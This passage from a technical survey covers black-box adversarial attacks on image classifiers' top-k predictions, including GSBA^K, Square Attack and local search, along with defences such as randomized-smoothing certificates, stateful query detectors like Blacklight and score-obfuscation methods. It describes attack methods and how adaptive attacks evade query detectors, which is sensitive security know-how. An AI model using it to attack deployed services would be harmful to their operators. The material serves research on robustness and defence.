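| (−1.54, −2) | B | 2.52 |
| (−1, −2.24) | A | 2.45 |

The search zigzags between the two boundaries and has not reached the minimum of 2.24 after three rounds. With a single flat boundary, it would have needed only one round. CGBA's search likewise loses efficiency as the boundary becomes more curved.

### Square Attack with a longer list

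Reza and colleagues compared GSBA^K with Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), a score-based attack that does not estimate gradients. Square Attack uses a random search much like Sparse-RS, but it changes square regions and limits the L2 or L-infinity size of the change.

In the L2 version, the attacker first covers the image with a 5 × 5 grid of random patterns, scaled so that the total change equals the limit. At each step, they pick two square windows at random, erase the change in one and strengthen the change in the other as far as the limit allows. The squares of the L2 sizes add, so if the windows hold changes of size 1.2 and 0.5, the second can grow to √(1.2² + 0.5²) = 1.3 without altering the total. The attacker submits the result and keeps it only if the loss falls.

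The windows shrink on a fixed schedule, starting at 10% of the image's area, or 71 × 71 pixels for a 224 × 224 image. Their area halves eight times over 10,000 queries, leaving them about four pixels wide. Squares suit convolutional networks, whose filters also cover small square regions. In a test of the L-infinity version on ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries when it changed squares and 339 when it changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels.

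The original loss is the rank margin at k = 1. For the top-k version, Reza and colleagues replaced the highest wrong-class score with the k-th highest. Both attacks therefore have the same objective, and the comparison tests their search methods.

### Success on ImageNet

Reza and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images. With an L2 limit of 2 and 10,000 queries per image, GSBA^K succeeded more often at every k.

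| k | GSBA^K | Square Attack | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 85.6% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 69.1% | 14.6 |
| 3 | 77.3% | 56.8% | 20.5 |
| 4 | 72.3% | 50.5% | 21.8 |

An L2 change of 2 is small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it moves each value by about 1.3 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Andriushchenko and colleagues had tested Square Attack with a limit of 5, and it failed on 0.7% of the ResNet-50 images at k = 1, compared with 14.4% here.

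The lead is too large to be chance, since sampling 1,000 images adds an uncertainty of one or two points to each rate. But part of the lead may come from settings. The window size of 10% suited a limit of 5 and k = 1, and a different size might work better for a smaller limit or a longer list.

Both attacks become less effective as k grows, even though both now target the rank margin. GSBA^K's failure rate rises from 5.4% to 27.7%. Some decline is inevitable, but Zhang and Wu's white-box attack pushed the true label out of ResNet-50's top five on every image, with an average L2 change of 0.65. Most of the failures at k = 4 therefore probably occur on images where a small enough change exists but 10,000 queries were too few to find it.

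With only 1,000 queries, the order on ResNet-50 reverses and Square Attack succeeds more often. This is probably because Square Attack starts with a change exactly at the limit, so any query can succeed, including the first. GSBA^K starts by crossing the boundary wherever it can, often far beyond the limit, and succeeds only after enough rounds have reduced the change to within the limit.

The reversal disappears when the limit is 1 and almost disappears on VGG-16. Random squares seldom work when the limit is 1, so the early start probably helps little there. An attacker with few queries and a large limit may therefore do better with Square Attack, while GSBA^K is the better choice for small changes and long runs. A single GSBA^K run also shows how small a change it can find, whereas Square Attack has to run again for each new limit.

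### Replacing the whole list

Reza and colleagues also tested longer lists, but there they counted an attack as successful only if none of the original k labels remained. If the list was "cat, dog, fox", an attack that produced "dog, fox, car" would fail even though it removed the true label, "cat". On ImageNet, the labels just below the first are often closely related to the true one, and changes that lower one may leave another in place. The success rates from this test are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table above, and they probably understate how often the attack could remove just the true label.

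The targeted version of GSBA^K is stricter still, because the attacker chooses the k labels that must fill the list, in any order. The attack succeeds when the lowest-scoring target scores higher than every label outside the set. At k = 1, an attacker can start from a photograph of the target class and move it towards the original image. For larger k, the starting image must already have all k targets in its top-k list, and such a photograph may not exist for an arbitrary set of labels.

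Reza and colleagues found in their work on CGBA that targeted attacks also face less favourable geometry, because the boundaries are often more sharply curved. Their variant for this case, CGBA-H, uses the semicircle only to pick a direction. If the estimated gradient is at 60° to the diameter, the attacker tries 30°, then 15°, and so on until a point on the semicircle succeeds. A binary search along the straight line from that point to the original image then finds the boundary. Starting from the best of several target photographs, instead of a random one, improved the results considerably.

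Reza and colleagues also report that, in tests on PASCAL VOC, GSBA^K works against classifiers that assign several labels to one image. *TkML-AP* had attacked such classifiers with white-box access, so this result extends the threat to attackers who can only read scores.

### Beside local search

At k = 4, GSBA^K succeeded on 72.3% of images and local search on 59.3%, but these figures come from different tasks.

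| | Local search | GSBA^K |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Network | Network-in-Network | ResNet-50 |
| Limit on the change | 750 pixels | L2 size of 2 |
| Queries per image | up to about 90,000 (estimated) | 10,000 |

Neither attack could work under the other's limit. Turning one black pixel white changes its three color values by 1 each, for an L2 size of √3 ≈ 1.73. Turning two white gives 2.45, which is already over GSBA^K's limit. Local search changes five pixels in its first round, and moving them all by half the range would give an L2 size of 1.94, so GSBA^K's limit would allow about one such round. GSBA^K changes practically all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, 67 times as many as local search is allowed to change.

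The query counts differ both in size and in what they include. Reza and colleagues set a budget that includes the noise samples, while Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan limited only the number of rounds. A fair comparison would run both attacks on one network with the same scores and query budget, then report success at several limits in both L0 and L2.

### Lists without scores

Many services return too little information for either attack. According to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), cloud vision services often reveal only the top label. If a service returns the whole top-K list without scores, CGBA can in principle be adapted. Its gradient estimate weights each noise sample by +1 if the noisy image fools the network and −1 if it does not, and the attacker can count the network as fooled when the true label is absent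 from the list.

This loses information. In the four-pixel example, none of the three patterns removes "cat" from the top two, so all three get a weight of −1 and the estimate depends only on the noise. CGBA avoids this by estimating at the boundary, where small changes can alter the answer. If the same three patterns had the same effects there, their weights would be +1, −1 and +1, and the sum would be (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1). The attacker would then brighten the third pixel, even though the scores showed that they should darken it.

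Several later attacks still deal with single labels. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) extends CGBA by estimating the boundary's curvature as the attack proceeds, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also needs only the top label. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses scores, as GSBA^K does, but alters the picture through an image generator. Its results for one group of attacks imply that each pixel value typically changes by 7–8% of its range, compared with about 0.5% for a change with an L2 size of 2. Such an attack relies on the altered picture looking natural, even though it differs noticeably from the original.

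## Proving that a label stays in the top k

One attack can fail where another succeeds. FGSM, for example, failed on four networks that local search fooled easily. To prove that a label stays in the top k, a defender has to show that no change to the input up to some size, even one nobody has tried, can push it out.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an image smaller than a given size, called the certified radius, can push a given label out of the top-k prediction. For large networks, certificates usually come from randomized smoothing, which Jia and colleagues extended from single labels to longer lists in 2019.

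### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier around an existing network. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies of it and adds a different random number to every pixel value of each copy. The numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The network's top-ranked label for each copy counts as one vote, and the k labels with the most votes form the smoothed classifier's top-k prediction.

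The probabilities in this method are shares of the vote, not softmax outputs. If the network ranks "cat" first on 60% of all possible noisy copies, "cat" has a probability of 0.6, however confident the network was about each copy.

An attacker's change shifts all the copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the copies of the altered image are distributed much like those of the original, so the vote can't change much, whatever network cast it. The worst case is a network that gives the true label to exactly those copies that lie furthest from where the attacker is heading. If the true label's probability is p and the change has L2 size R, its probability afterwards is at least

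Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.5, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, the true label keeps at least Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31% of the vote. By the same argument, the total probability of a group of wrong labels can rise from Q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(Q) + R/σ).

### The L2 certificate

Since k wrong labels must overtake the true one, take the k strongest, and let Q₁ be the probability of the weakest of them, Q₂ the total for the weakest two, and so on up to Qₖ. The certified radius of Jia and colleagues is the R that solves

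Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = min over t of Φ(Φ⁻¹(Qₜ) + R/σ)/t, for t = 1, …, k.

The left side is the lowest probability the true label can fall to. The right side is an upper bound on the probability of the weakest of the k rivals. If the probabilities of t rivals add up to at most some total, the smallest of them is at most that total divided by t, which is why the formula divides by t. Each t gives a valid bound, and the smallest bound gives the largest radius.

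At k = 1 there is one rival, with probability q, and the equation has an exact solution:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

Suppose σ is 0.5, the true label has probability 0.5, and the two strongest rivals have 0.3 and 0.15. At k = 1 the certified radius is 0.25 × 0.524 ≈ 0.13. At k = 2 the rival with 0.15 must also overtake the true label, and applying the same formula to it gives 0.26. The limit from both rivals together is 0.24, so the certified radius is the larger value, 0.26.

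The sum matters when the rivals are closer together.

| Rivals | Radius at k = 1 | k = 2, weaker rival alone | k = 2, both rivals together | Certified radius at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.23 and 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In the second row, a change of size 0.24 could raise either rival alone to about 0.4, but not both at once, because each noisy copy counts as only one vote. Together the rivals can reach at most 0.64, so the weaker one can reach at most 0.32, which is also the lowest the true label can fall. Treating the rivals separately would ignore this limit and give a smaller radius of 0.19.

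A cruder version uses only the true label's votes and assumes that the rivals may divide the rest in any way. The equation then reduces to

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1))).

The term 1/(k + 1) is the highest probability that a label outside the top k can have. With p = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0 at k = 1, 0.22 at k = 2 and 0.48 at k = 5.

### Sample size, confidence and results

Nobody can run a network on every possible noisy copy of an image, so Jia and colleagues drew 100,000 copies for each image and estimated the label probabilities from the network's predictions. They used a lower bound for the true label and upper bounds for the other labels, chosen so that all the bounds hold together with at least 99.9% confidence. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, this allows each bound a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

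In the example with rivals at 0.3 and 0.15, the bounds would be about 0.49 for the true label, and 0.31 and 0.16 for the rivals. The radius at k = 2 would fall from 0.26 to 0.25. With 1,000 copies instead of 100,000, the radius would be about 0.15.

Certified top-k accuracy at a given perturbation size is the share of test images whose true label has a certified radius of at least that size. With σ = 0.5 and a ResNet-50, the certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 size of 0.5 was 46.6% for k = 1, 57.8% for k = 3 and 62.8% for k = 5. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110, it was 45.2% for k = 1, 58.8% for k = 2 and 67.2% for k = 3.

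An L2 size of 0.5 is small, but white-box attacks work at about this scale. Zhang and Wu's changes averaged 0.65 on an ordinary ResNet-50 at k = 5. For 62.8% of images, no change below 0.5 can push the true label out of the smoothed classifier's top five. The other 37.2% include images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong without any attack, and images for which the proof fails even though there may be no successful change below 0.5.

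Jia and colleagues also proved that their radius is tight. For any larger change, they can construct a network that has the same vote probabilities on the original image but drops the label from the top k, so nobody can prove a larger radius from those probabilities alone. A real network may still resist much larger changes, and a proof that used more information about it could show this.

The L2 certificate offers little protection against sparse attacks, because turning a single black pixel white changes the image by more than three times the certified radius in these results.

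### Removing pixels at random

Sparse attacks call for a different kind of randomization. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi had developed for k = 1. The program keeps e randomly chosen pixels of each copy and replaces the rest with a fixed value, instead of adding noise. The network, trained on such images, again votes on each copy.

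If an attacker changes r pixels, most copies don't contain any of them. Those copies are identical to copies of the original image, so their votes can't change, whatever colours the attacker chose. For an image with d pixels, the probability that a copy contains at least one changed pixel is

h = 1 − C(d − r, e)/C(d, e),

where C(d, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels from d. At worst, the true label loses a share h of the vote and its rivals gain it. The label is therefore certain to stay in the top k if

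p − h > min over t of (Qₜ + h)/t.

On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues kept 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in each copy, so at least one of five changed pixels appears in 9.6% of copies. With the same probabilities as before, 0.5 for the true label and 0.3 and 0.15 for its rivals, the certificate at k = 1 covers five changed pixels, because the true label keeps at least 0.404 and the leading rival can't exceed 0.396. At k = 2 it covers ten, because the true label keeps at least 0.318 and the two rivals share at most 0.632, so the weaker one has at most 0.316.

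The table shows certified accuracy on 500 test images from each dataset, again with 100,000 copies per image and 99.9% confidence.

| Pixels changed | CIFAR-10, k = 1 | CIFAR-10, k = 3 | ImageNet, k = 1 | ImageNet, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 88.6% | 63.4% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 71.8% | 86.0% | 62.8% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 83.8% | 61.8% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 66.0% | 81.4% | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| 5 | 63.6% | 78.0% | 60.8% | 69.2% |

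The 2019 certificate gives much weaker results when converted from L2 distance to a number of changed pixels. Changing five pixels can move an image by an L2 distance of up to √15 ≈ 3.9, and at k = 3 the converted certificate covered only 9.0% of ImageNet images and 0.4% of CIFAR-10 images.

The new certificate is exactly tight at k = 1. For larger k it is "almost" tight, meaning that any certificate based on the same vote probabilities could cover at most one more pixel.

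Smoothing is a strong defense against attacks that change very few pixels. With five pixels, the GRS attack left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifying only 6.0% of images correctly, while the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to classify at least 63.6% correctly under any attack of that size. The networks differ, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

The guarantee holds only for a limited number of changed pixels. Even if every copy votes for the true label, the condition above requires h to be below k/(k + 1). With the settings used here, this limits the certificate to 34 pixels on ImageNet at k = 1 and 68 at k = 3. On CIFAR-10 the limits are 13 and 27. The certificate therefore doesn't cover the 50-pixel attacks that Croce and colleagues ran on ImageNet at k = 1. Keeping fewer pixels in each copy would raise the limits but give the network less of the image to recognise.

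### What the guarantee costs

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed for prediction and certification as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. A processor that classifies 1,000 images per second would need 100 seconds to certify one image with 100,000 copies. Producing the list also takes many copies. The 2019 procedure returns no list if two neighbouring labels among the first k + 1 have vote counts that are too close.

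Both methods also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In the L2 method, stronger noise makes certified accuracy fall more slowly as the attacks grow, but it also makes the images harder to recognise. Keeping fewer pixels has the same two effects in the L0 method, where the network sees only 2% of the pixels in an ImageNet image or 5% of those in a CIFAR-10 image.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, makes clear that the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The network inside it is no safer than before, so a company that certifies the smoothed classifier but answers customers with a single run of the network gives them no guarantee.

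Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, also object that certified accuracy measures whether the true label stays on the list, but a system in use doesn't know which label is true. The system could certify every label on the list and take the smallest radius, but this is stricter than necessary. If "cat" is far ahead while "dog" and "fox" are nearly tied for second, a tiny change can replace "dog" with "fox" in the top two while "cat" stays safely in first place.

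Their alternative guarantees that at least one of the top-1, top-2, …, top-K sets can't change. It limits how quickly the network's logits can vary, so it needs no sampling and little more than one run of the network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, allowing sets of up to five labels raised certified accuracy from 28.1% to 36.0% at an L2 perturbation size of 0.141. The guarantee is useful for a system in operation. The objection matters little when measuring how often an attacker can push the true label out of the top k for a test image, because the tester knows the label.

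### Later certificates

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023; presented at AAAI 2024) divides the pixels among many small models that vote on the label. Each pixel belongs to exactly one model, so changing a pixel can alter at most one vote. At k = 1, the number of changed pixels the method certifies against is half the vote gap between the top two labels, rounded down. If the top label leads by 60 votes to 35, it is guaranteed to stay first when up to 12 pixels change.

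Hammoudeh and Lowd's guarantee involves no sampling and no chance of error, and it still holds if the attacker also altered the same pixels in the training images. The median certificate on CIFAR-10 covered 13 pixels, compared with 10 for randomized ablation, and the method was up to 3,000 times faster. The guarantee also extends to top-k predictions.

*RRISE* (2026) keeps randomized smoothing but trains a second network to predict the vote, which gives a certified radius in one run. So far the method covers only k = 1. The guarantee assumes that new images resemble those used to calibrate the predictions, which is doubtful if an attacker chose the new images.

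For longer lists, the clearest improvement is for patch attacks, in which the attacker may change everything inside one square. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a network to classify narrow vertical strips of the image, and each strip's result counts as one vote. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most 50 strips, so the attacker controls at most 50 votes.

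Earlier methods compared the true label with each rival separately. In one example from the paper, "panda" has 9 votes, "dog" 4 and "cat" 4, and a patch covers three of the strips that voted for "panda", leaving it with 6. Giving the three captured votes to either "dog" or "cat" would raise that rival to 7, so the separate comparisons can guarantee "panda" only third place. But the attacker can't give the same three votes to both rivals. Bringing both level with "panda" would take two votes each, or four in all, so "panda" is certain to stay in the top two. CostCert, the method developed by Zhou and colleagues, calculates this minimum number of votes and compares it with the number the attacker controls.

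The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch of 32 × 32 pixels with that of PatchGuard, an earlier method.

| k | CostCert | PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| 4 | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 62.2% |

PatchGuard leads at k = 1 because it also discards suspicious votes, which lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. CostCert's advantage grows with k, since comparing the true label with each rival separately counts the attacker's votes once for every rival. Its advantage also grows with patch size, and at 96 × 96 pixels PatchGuard certified no ImageNet images at k = 5 or k = 10. Neither method helps much against attacks that alter scattered pixels, because each pixel lies in 19 strips and about a dozen well-spaced pixels could affect nearly all the strips.

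Other researchers certify the original network without smoothing it. This is hard because there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 28 × 28 image. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) made the leading program for this task 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests by calculating tighter limits on the network's outputs.

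*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) calculates such limits for large groups of cases at once and splits a group only if the limits are inconclusive. With five changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The best previous program verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively. The networks were small classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing pictures), and the proofs cover only k = 1.

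Extending this approach to longer lists looks possible because Deng and colleagues already calculate a limit for each wrong label. If fewer than k wrong labels can overtake the true label, it must stay in the top k. But this test considers each wrong label separately, so, like PatchGuard, it would fail to certify some images on which the attacker can push any one wrong label above the true one but not k of them at once.

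## Adversarial training and defences that watch or disturb queries

Certificates for large networks usually take many runs of the network for each image. Other defences need less computation and make attacks harder, but they guarantee nothing. A defender can train the network on altered images, look for suspicious series of queries, or change the scores that the service returns. Researchers have tested nearly all of these defences only at k = 1.

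### Two findings on adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to give altered images their correct labels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan trained networks on images altered by local search, but this improved resistance to new local-search images by only 1–2% on average. They did not report k for this test, but it was probably 1, as in most of their experiments. Tursynbek and colleagues ran kFool at k = 5 on ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained on PGD images made for k = 1. Fooling these networks took larger changes to the images than fooling an ordinary one.

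Both results could be right, because Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan measured how often the attack succeeds, while Tursynbek and colleagues measured how large the change has to be. Suppose local search needs 30 pixels to fool an ordinary network and 60 to fool a retrained one. Both numbers are far below the attack's limit of 750 pixels, so its success rate would hardly change even though it needs twice as many pixels. kFool has no limit on the size of its changes and removed the original label from the top five for 99.8% of images on an ordinary ImageNet network, so its success rate would probably also be a poor measure of the effect of training.

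The benefit of adversarial training also depends on how the attack changes the image. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan say the gain is small because images with a few altered pixels don't resemble the original data. This explanation is incomplete, because dense adversarial images don't resemble ordinary photographs either, yet training on them helps. A more likely reason is that a sparse attack can move a pixel across its whole range, which is harder to train against than a small change to every pixel. Training against dense attacks gives limited protection against sparse ones, as Zhong and Liu showed by attacking one such network.

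The training methods probably also differed. Adversarial training with PGD normally generates new adversarial images throughout training, so each attack targets the current network. Local search took 0.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so attacking all 50,000 training images once would take about eight hours, and training usually needs dozens of passes. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan may therefore have generated their images only once. If so, the network could learn those images and remain vulnerable to a new search.

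Adversarial training at k = 1 can also help at k = 5, because any attack that removes a label from the top five also removes it from first place. If training raises the smallest successful change to the input at k = 1 from 0.5 to 1.5, no change below 1.5 can succeed at k = 5. That is an improvement if a change of 1.0 was previously enough at k = 5, but not necessarily if the attacker already needed 2.0. kFool does not find the smallest change, so its results suggest, but do not prove, that the minimum at k = 5 grew.

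### Watching for similar queries

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suspected that a careful analysis of queries might stop their local-search attack. The attack is an easy target for such analysis because its queries are so similar. In the first round on a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker sends about 102 probes, each differing from the original in one pixel, so any two probes differ in at most two pixels.

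A stateful detector keeps a record of earlier queries to detect attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists its usual parts: a feature extractor, which turns each image into a short description; a store of past descriptions; and a similarity threshold. If a new description is more similar to a stored one than the threshold allows, the service rejects the query or bans the account.

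Chen, Carlini and Wagner described the first such detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A small neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, and slightly shifted or rotated copies get similar numbers. The detector averages the distance from a new query to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account, and raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would cause a false alarm if customers sent them in random order.

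After an alarm, the service cancels the account and can clear its history, so the attacker uses up one account for each alarm before the attack succeeds. Two label-only attacks always succeeded eventually, but one caused 6,377 alarms in about 325,200 queries and the other caused 288 in about 14,720, which is one alarm per 51 queries in both cases. The detector needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison, so it could hardly have raised alarms sooner. At the same rate, local search on CIFAR-10 would cause up to about 70 alarms per success at k = 1 and 170 at k = 4.

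An attacker with many accounts can spread the queries among them. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compare each query with those from all accounts, which requires a fast method. Comparing one ImageNet image directly with a million stored ones took 23 minutes on their server. Blacklight works as follows:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, which removes most small changes.
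2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for MNIST and ImageNet).
3. Convert each run into a hash, a number from which nobody can practically recover the run.
4. Keep 50 of the hashes, chosen by numerical order, as the image's fingerprint.
5. Raise an alarm if the fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes, such as 25, with any stored fingerprint.

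A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs. Each pixel has three colour values, and each value lies in at most 20 runs, so two probes that differ in two pixels differ in at most 120 runs, or 4%. About 48 of their 50 hashes should therefore match. Blacklight would almost certainly detect local search at the second query, although Li and colleagues did not test Blacklight against this attack.

The evaluation of Blacklight uses three measures. The detection rate is the share of attacks that trigger an alarm before they succeed, coverage is the share of an attack's queries that trigger one, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate queries that do. Coverage matters because a persistent attacker continues after the first alarm and uses any answers the service still returns. Blacklight detected all five attacks tested, usually within two to six queries, and its coverage was above 90% for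 all but one of them. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Chen et al. and Li et al. tested only attacks at k = 1. Their detectors compare images and ignore labels, so increasing k should not delay the first alarm.

### Telling attackers from security cameras

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that innocent queries can also be very similar to one another. For example, a security camera that keeps sending frames of the same car park looks much like an attacker to Blacklight.

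*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a check on the scores. An attacker uses each answer to choose later queries, so the scores tend to drift, whereas Lee and colleagues expect scores for camera frames to vary without a pattern. Their detector first groups similar queries, using a threshold low enough to let in many innocent ones. Once a group contains 15 queries, the detector examines how the probability of the first image's top-ranked label changes across the group. It raises an alarm if the Ljung–Box test, a standard test of whether values in a series depend on earlier ones, gives a p-value below 0.025.

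The table shows how many of the 100 series of each kind caused an alarm. Each series contained 50 ImageNet queries. Lee and colleagues tuned one version of Blacklight to make as few mistakes as possible overall.

| Series | Lee and colleagues | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 41 |
| Unrelated images | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Noisy copies of one image | 0 | 76 | 0 |
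| Successive camera frames | 0 | 96 | 0 |

Even with no false alarms in 300 innocent series, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%, which would be too high for a service with millions of customers. Some cameras would also produce a drift without any attack. If a dog slowly walks out of the picture, the probability of "dog" falls much as it does in an attack.

In another test, Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among innocent ones. On ImageNet, their detector found nearly all the attack queries and wrongly flagged 6% of the innocent ones, while Blacklight found 91% and wrongly flagged 42%. These false alarm rates depend heavily on the mix of images. Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from camera frames, which made up 2,000 of the 7,000 innocent images, so a service that rarely receives camera frames would see far fewer false alarms.

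The extra check needs little time or storage. About 30,000 ImageNet queries took 2.5 minutes, or 5 milliseconds each, and the stored data took up about 25 megabytes. The check does delay the alarm, which came within 45 queries on average on ImageNet. The alarm would probably take longer against local search, because the first round of probes does not depend on earlier answers. Lee and colleagues tested only k = 1, but an attack on a longer list has to push the same probability down even further, so the drift should still appear.

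Attackers who know about a detector can make their queries less alike. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack that Blacklight never detected. Lee and colleagues tried an adaptive method with two attacks, which succeeded against Blacklight on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images. Neither attack succeeded against Lee and colleagues' own similarity check within 50,000 queries, but the test used only 20 images per dataset, so the true success rate could be as high as about 14%.

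Stateful detectors also miss attacks prepared on a different network, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Adversarial images made by local search on one network sometimes work against another.

### Returning misleading scores

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) describe the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which accepts every query but changes the probabilities it returns. Many score-based attacks at k = 1 try to shrink the gap between the two highest probabilities. GCD uses the network's gradients to calculate which change to the image would shrink this gap fastest, then looks for slightly different probabilities that would point an attacker in another direction. It keeps the top label the same and aims to keep the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities within 0.5.

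Most earlier defences of this kind add random noise, which an attacker can average out by repeating queries. GCD always gives the same answer for the same image, so repetition doesn't help.

Javeri and colleagues ran four untargeted attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The table gives success rates for three of the attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Random logit scaling, an earlier defence, multiplies all the logits by one random number.

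| Attack | No defence | Random logit scaling | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, L2 | 87.8% | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 99.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| SignAttack, L-infinity | 99.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| BruSLeAttack, L0 | 79.8% | 51.8% | 38.6% |

The average number of queries per successful L2 Square Attack also fell, from 466 to 21. The few images on which the attack still succeeded were probably the easiest ones, so the drop doesn't mean that GCD made the attack faster.

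GCD was least effective against the sparse attack, BruSLeAttack, perhaps because the defence's theoretical guarantee weakens as the attacker's steps get larger. The guarantee therefore offers little assurance against attacks that move pixels across their whole range. It is stronger against an attacker who tries small random steps and keeps those that seem to help. If the direction implied by the returned scores is at an angle θ to the true one, this attacker makes the wrong decision in about θ/180° of cases. The average angle on ten CIFAR-10 images was about 25° to 28°, which gives 14–16% wrong decisions.

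An angle below 90° also means that the misleading direction still points partly the right way. GCD therefore slows an attacker down, which may be enough to defeat one limited to 1,000 queries, but Reza and colleagues allowed GSBA^K 10,000.

The results were less clear on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. AAA, another defence that alters scores, did better than GCD in three of five tests. Two adaptive versions of Square Attack succeeded on at most 30.1% of images with GCD, compared with 40.5% with AAA. But the ordinary L-infinity Square Attack succeeded more often against GCD, on 33.8% of images. The adaptive versions were built for other kinds of defence, so their results are weak evidence of how well GCD would resist an attacker who had studied it.

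GCD adds about 15% to the time per query and does not lower top-1 accuracy, but it changes the scores considerably. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to an image's probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, so about 29% of the total probability moved between labels.

GCD protects only the first label, so it could cause errors when k > 1, which Javeri and colleagues did not test. Suppose a network gives "cat" 0.50, "dog" 0.20 and "fox" 0.12. GCD could return 0.50, 0.12 and 0.20 for the same labels, a total change of only 0.16. If the true label is "dog", this would push it out of the top two without any attack. Random logit scaling can't cause this error because it multiplies every logit by the same positive number, which keeps their order.

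GCD may also protect longer lists less well. Once the true label has fallen to third place, the gap between the top two labels no longer involves it, but an attacker at k = 4 still has to push it down further. A version for longer lists could instead disguise the gap between the first label and the label in place k + 1, which equals the rank margin while the true label is first.

### Returning fewer scores or only labels

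According to *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025), image-recognition services often return scores for the first few labels. If a service returns five labels with their scores, an attacker at k = 5 cannot calculate the rank margin, which requires a sixth score. This would hinder GSBA^K. It would hardly affect local search, because the true label's probability stays visible until the attack succeeds in pushing that label off the list.

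Rounding the scores might do more against local search, especially on longer lists. At the average confidence Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report for k = 4, the true label's probability has to fall to 0.025 or less. If the service rounds to two decimal places, most probes near that level would return the same number, and the attacker could not tell which pixels matter.

Returning only labels stops local search and GSBA^K as published, but not attacks designed to use labels alone. Panebianco and colleagues describe these label-only attacks as generally less efficient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* presents one that works even against adversarially trained networks. Label-only attacks usually need more queries, which gives a stateful detector more to examine. The service can also use the scores it hides to detect attacks. Lee and colleagues' detector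 does this, and in their tests it found at least 98% of the queries from each of the three label-only attacks.
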